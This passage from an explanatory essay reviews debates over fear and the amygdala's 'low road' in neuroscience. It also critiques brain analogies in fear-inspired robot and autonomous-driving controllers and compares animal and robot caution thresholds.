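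His evidence comes partly from studies of people. When experimenters show a threat too briefly for someone to notice, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but the person reports no fear. Patients with amygdala damage can still have emotional experiences under some conditions.

*Understanding Emotions* (2021) recounts that LeDoux once wrote of a "fear system" and has since called that a mistake. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (2022), the confusion spread because many researchers used "fear" for a bodily state without feeling, but the public and other scientists assumed they meant conscious fear.

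Fanselow and others argue that a threat puts the brain into a central fear state, which coordinates freezing, changes in the body and, in people, the feeling of fear. A single state would explain why very different threats, such as a cat and a tone that predicts shock, produce much the same responses in a rat. In 2018 Fanselow and Zachary Pennington warned that LeDoux's division would take psychiatry back to a time when it relied on subjective reports. LeDoux replies that treatments for fear and anxiety have disappointed because researchers neglected subjective experience.

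The dispute depends on how often felt fear and defensive responses occur without each other. If a drug that reduces freezing in rats also reliably reduced felt fear in people, that would favour the view that one state underlies both. Brain imaging has not settled the matter. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* (2021) linked felt fear to activity spread across the brain. That fits LeDoux's view that the amygdala does not produce the feeling by itself, but it also fits the shared-state view, because a state that coordinates many responses would involve many regions.

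Artificial fear fits neither definition well. LeDoux would call a fear model a threat detector rather than fear. Fanselow would require it to coordinate a set of defensive responses, but in intrinsic fear it only lowers a learning target. LeDoux also gives an example of how loose wording can do harm. After researchers described a freezing circuit in flies as similar to mammals' "fear" circuits, journalists could easily conclude that flies feel afraid. A headline about "fearful" self-driving cars could mislead readers in the same way.

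### The dispute over the low road

Researchers identified the two routes from the thalamus to the amygdala by studying how rats respond to sounds. Many assumed that primates have a similar shortcut for vision, which would run from the eye to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, then to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and on to the amygdala. This "low road" would give a fast, crude warning before the visual cortex had finished its analysis.

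Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, found no evidence that such a route works in primates. In monkeys, the pulvinar responds about 60 to 80 milliseconds after an image appears. Some frontal areas of the cortex respond after 40 to 70 milliseconds, and the amygdala usually responds after 100 to 200. The supposed shortcut therefore has no obvious speed advantage.

Pessoa and Adolphs also describe S.M., a patient with complete damage to the amygdala on both sides. In a test that hid faces behind a flashing pattern, she became aware of fearful faces sooner than happy ones, by about the same margin as healthy people. Fast detection of fearful faces therefore does not always require the amygdala. They propose that visual information reaches the amygdala in several waves along many routes, most of them through the cortex.

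More recent work has strengthened the anatomical case. In *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys*, Baldwin, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) injected the amygdala with tracers that travel back along nerve fibres to the cells that send signals there. They found some of these cells in the inferior pulvinar, which receives input from the part of the superior colliculus supplied by the eye. Earlier studies used an unreliable boundary and so assigned some of these cells to the neighbouring medial pulvinar. Rodents and tree shrews have what is probably the same connection.

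The route's function remains unproven. Baldwin and colleagues cite recordings in which the monkey amygdala responded to faces sooner than the visual areas of the temporal cortex that send it input, which supports the idea of a shortcut. They also cite an experiment in which switching off the main visual relay to the cortex eliminated visual responses in the superior colliculus, which suggests that the shortcut itself may depend on the cortex. Nobody has yet switched off the pulvinar's connection to test whether animals need it to process threats or to detect them quickly.

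Two 2026 studies look for a shortcut that carries sound information to the amygdala in humans. *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear* traced a path from the midbrain through the thalamus to the amygdala, using brain scans that estimate the course of nerve fibres. The path was associated with how fearful people said they were, but such scans cannot show what signals it carries. The other study, *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, links such a route to rapid changes in sound.

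This dispute matters more for models of the brain than for robots. Usai and Rizzo named their controller's fast route after the low road, but a quick, crude danger signal could help a robot even if primates lack one.

### Errors in brain analogies

Some engineering papers describe the brain incorrectly. Rong and colleagues write that the amygdala releases noradrenaline, for nervousness, and serotonin, for calmness. The amygdala gets its noradrenaline mostly from cells in the locus coeruleus and its serotonin mostly from cells in the raphe nuclei, both of which are in the brainstem. *A brainstem-central amygdala circuit underlies defensive responses to learned threats* (Gu, Piper and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit that runs from the brainstem to the amygdala.

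Brain-SAD also oversimplifies the roles of noradrenaline and serotonin. Its signal named after noradrenaline helps choose between two policies, but noradrenaline in the brain affects learning. Blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor in the amygdala before training impairs fear learning, but blocking it afterwards does not. Serotonin has many effects and does not simply oppose noradrenaline.

Brain-SAD's emergency policy is inspired by the hyperdirect pathway, a fast connection from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, deep in the brain. Neuroscientists mainly associate this pathway with stopping actions, which is also the subject of the study that Rong and colleagues cite for it. The analogy works for emergency braking but less well for active escape, in which the periaqueductal grey has a central role.

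*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* compares SAGE's expert takeover to a reflex, but the takeover is closer to asking for help. A reflex is fast and mostly automatic, while SAGE simulates several steps ahead and may then hand control to a person.

Faizan and colleagues present the fast route to the amygdala as established. Their model has a variable for the effect of past activation, and they interpret time constants of 200 milliseconds or more as longer-term sensitisation. At 200 milliseconds, only about 5% of a change remains after 0.6 seconds, whereas stress can sensitise people over weeks. Fixed questionnaire scores have to represent those slower effects in the model.

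Correcting these descriptions would not change how well the programs perform, but the errors matter when someone uses a program's performance as evidence about the brain, or argues that a program is safe because it resembles the brain.

### Likeness and usefulness as standards

A model meant to explain animal fear should be judged by how closely it matches the biology, including awkward features such as avoidance that lasts too long and fear that returns. It should also make predictions that experiments could disprove, as Armony's network did about the effect of damage to the auditory cortex.

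Resemblance to animal threat systems can also be useful in engineering, because animal defences evolved under many kinds of danger and some of their features address known weaknesses in agents. An agent that changed its type of response as danger approached could avoid both needless detours and late braking. Suppressing a fear without erasing it would let a robot be less cautious in one building while staying careful in another.

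An animal's defences suit the losses that animal faces, which can differ from a robot's. Suppose a rat loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and 100 by failing to flee from a real predator. It should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, even though up to 99 of every 100 flights would be unnecessary. If a warehouse robot loses 1 unit by stopping and 5 by bumping into a padded barrier, it should stop only when the chance of a bump is above 20%. If it used the rat's 1% threshold, it would spend much of its day standing still.

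By this standard, the designer should compare the fear signal with a simpler safety method on the same task, measuring how much harm occurs and how much work gets done with each. The signal doesn't have to resemble anything in the brain, and a controller that copied the amygdala perfectly could still fail this test.
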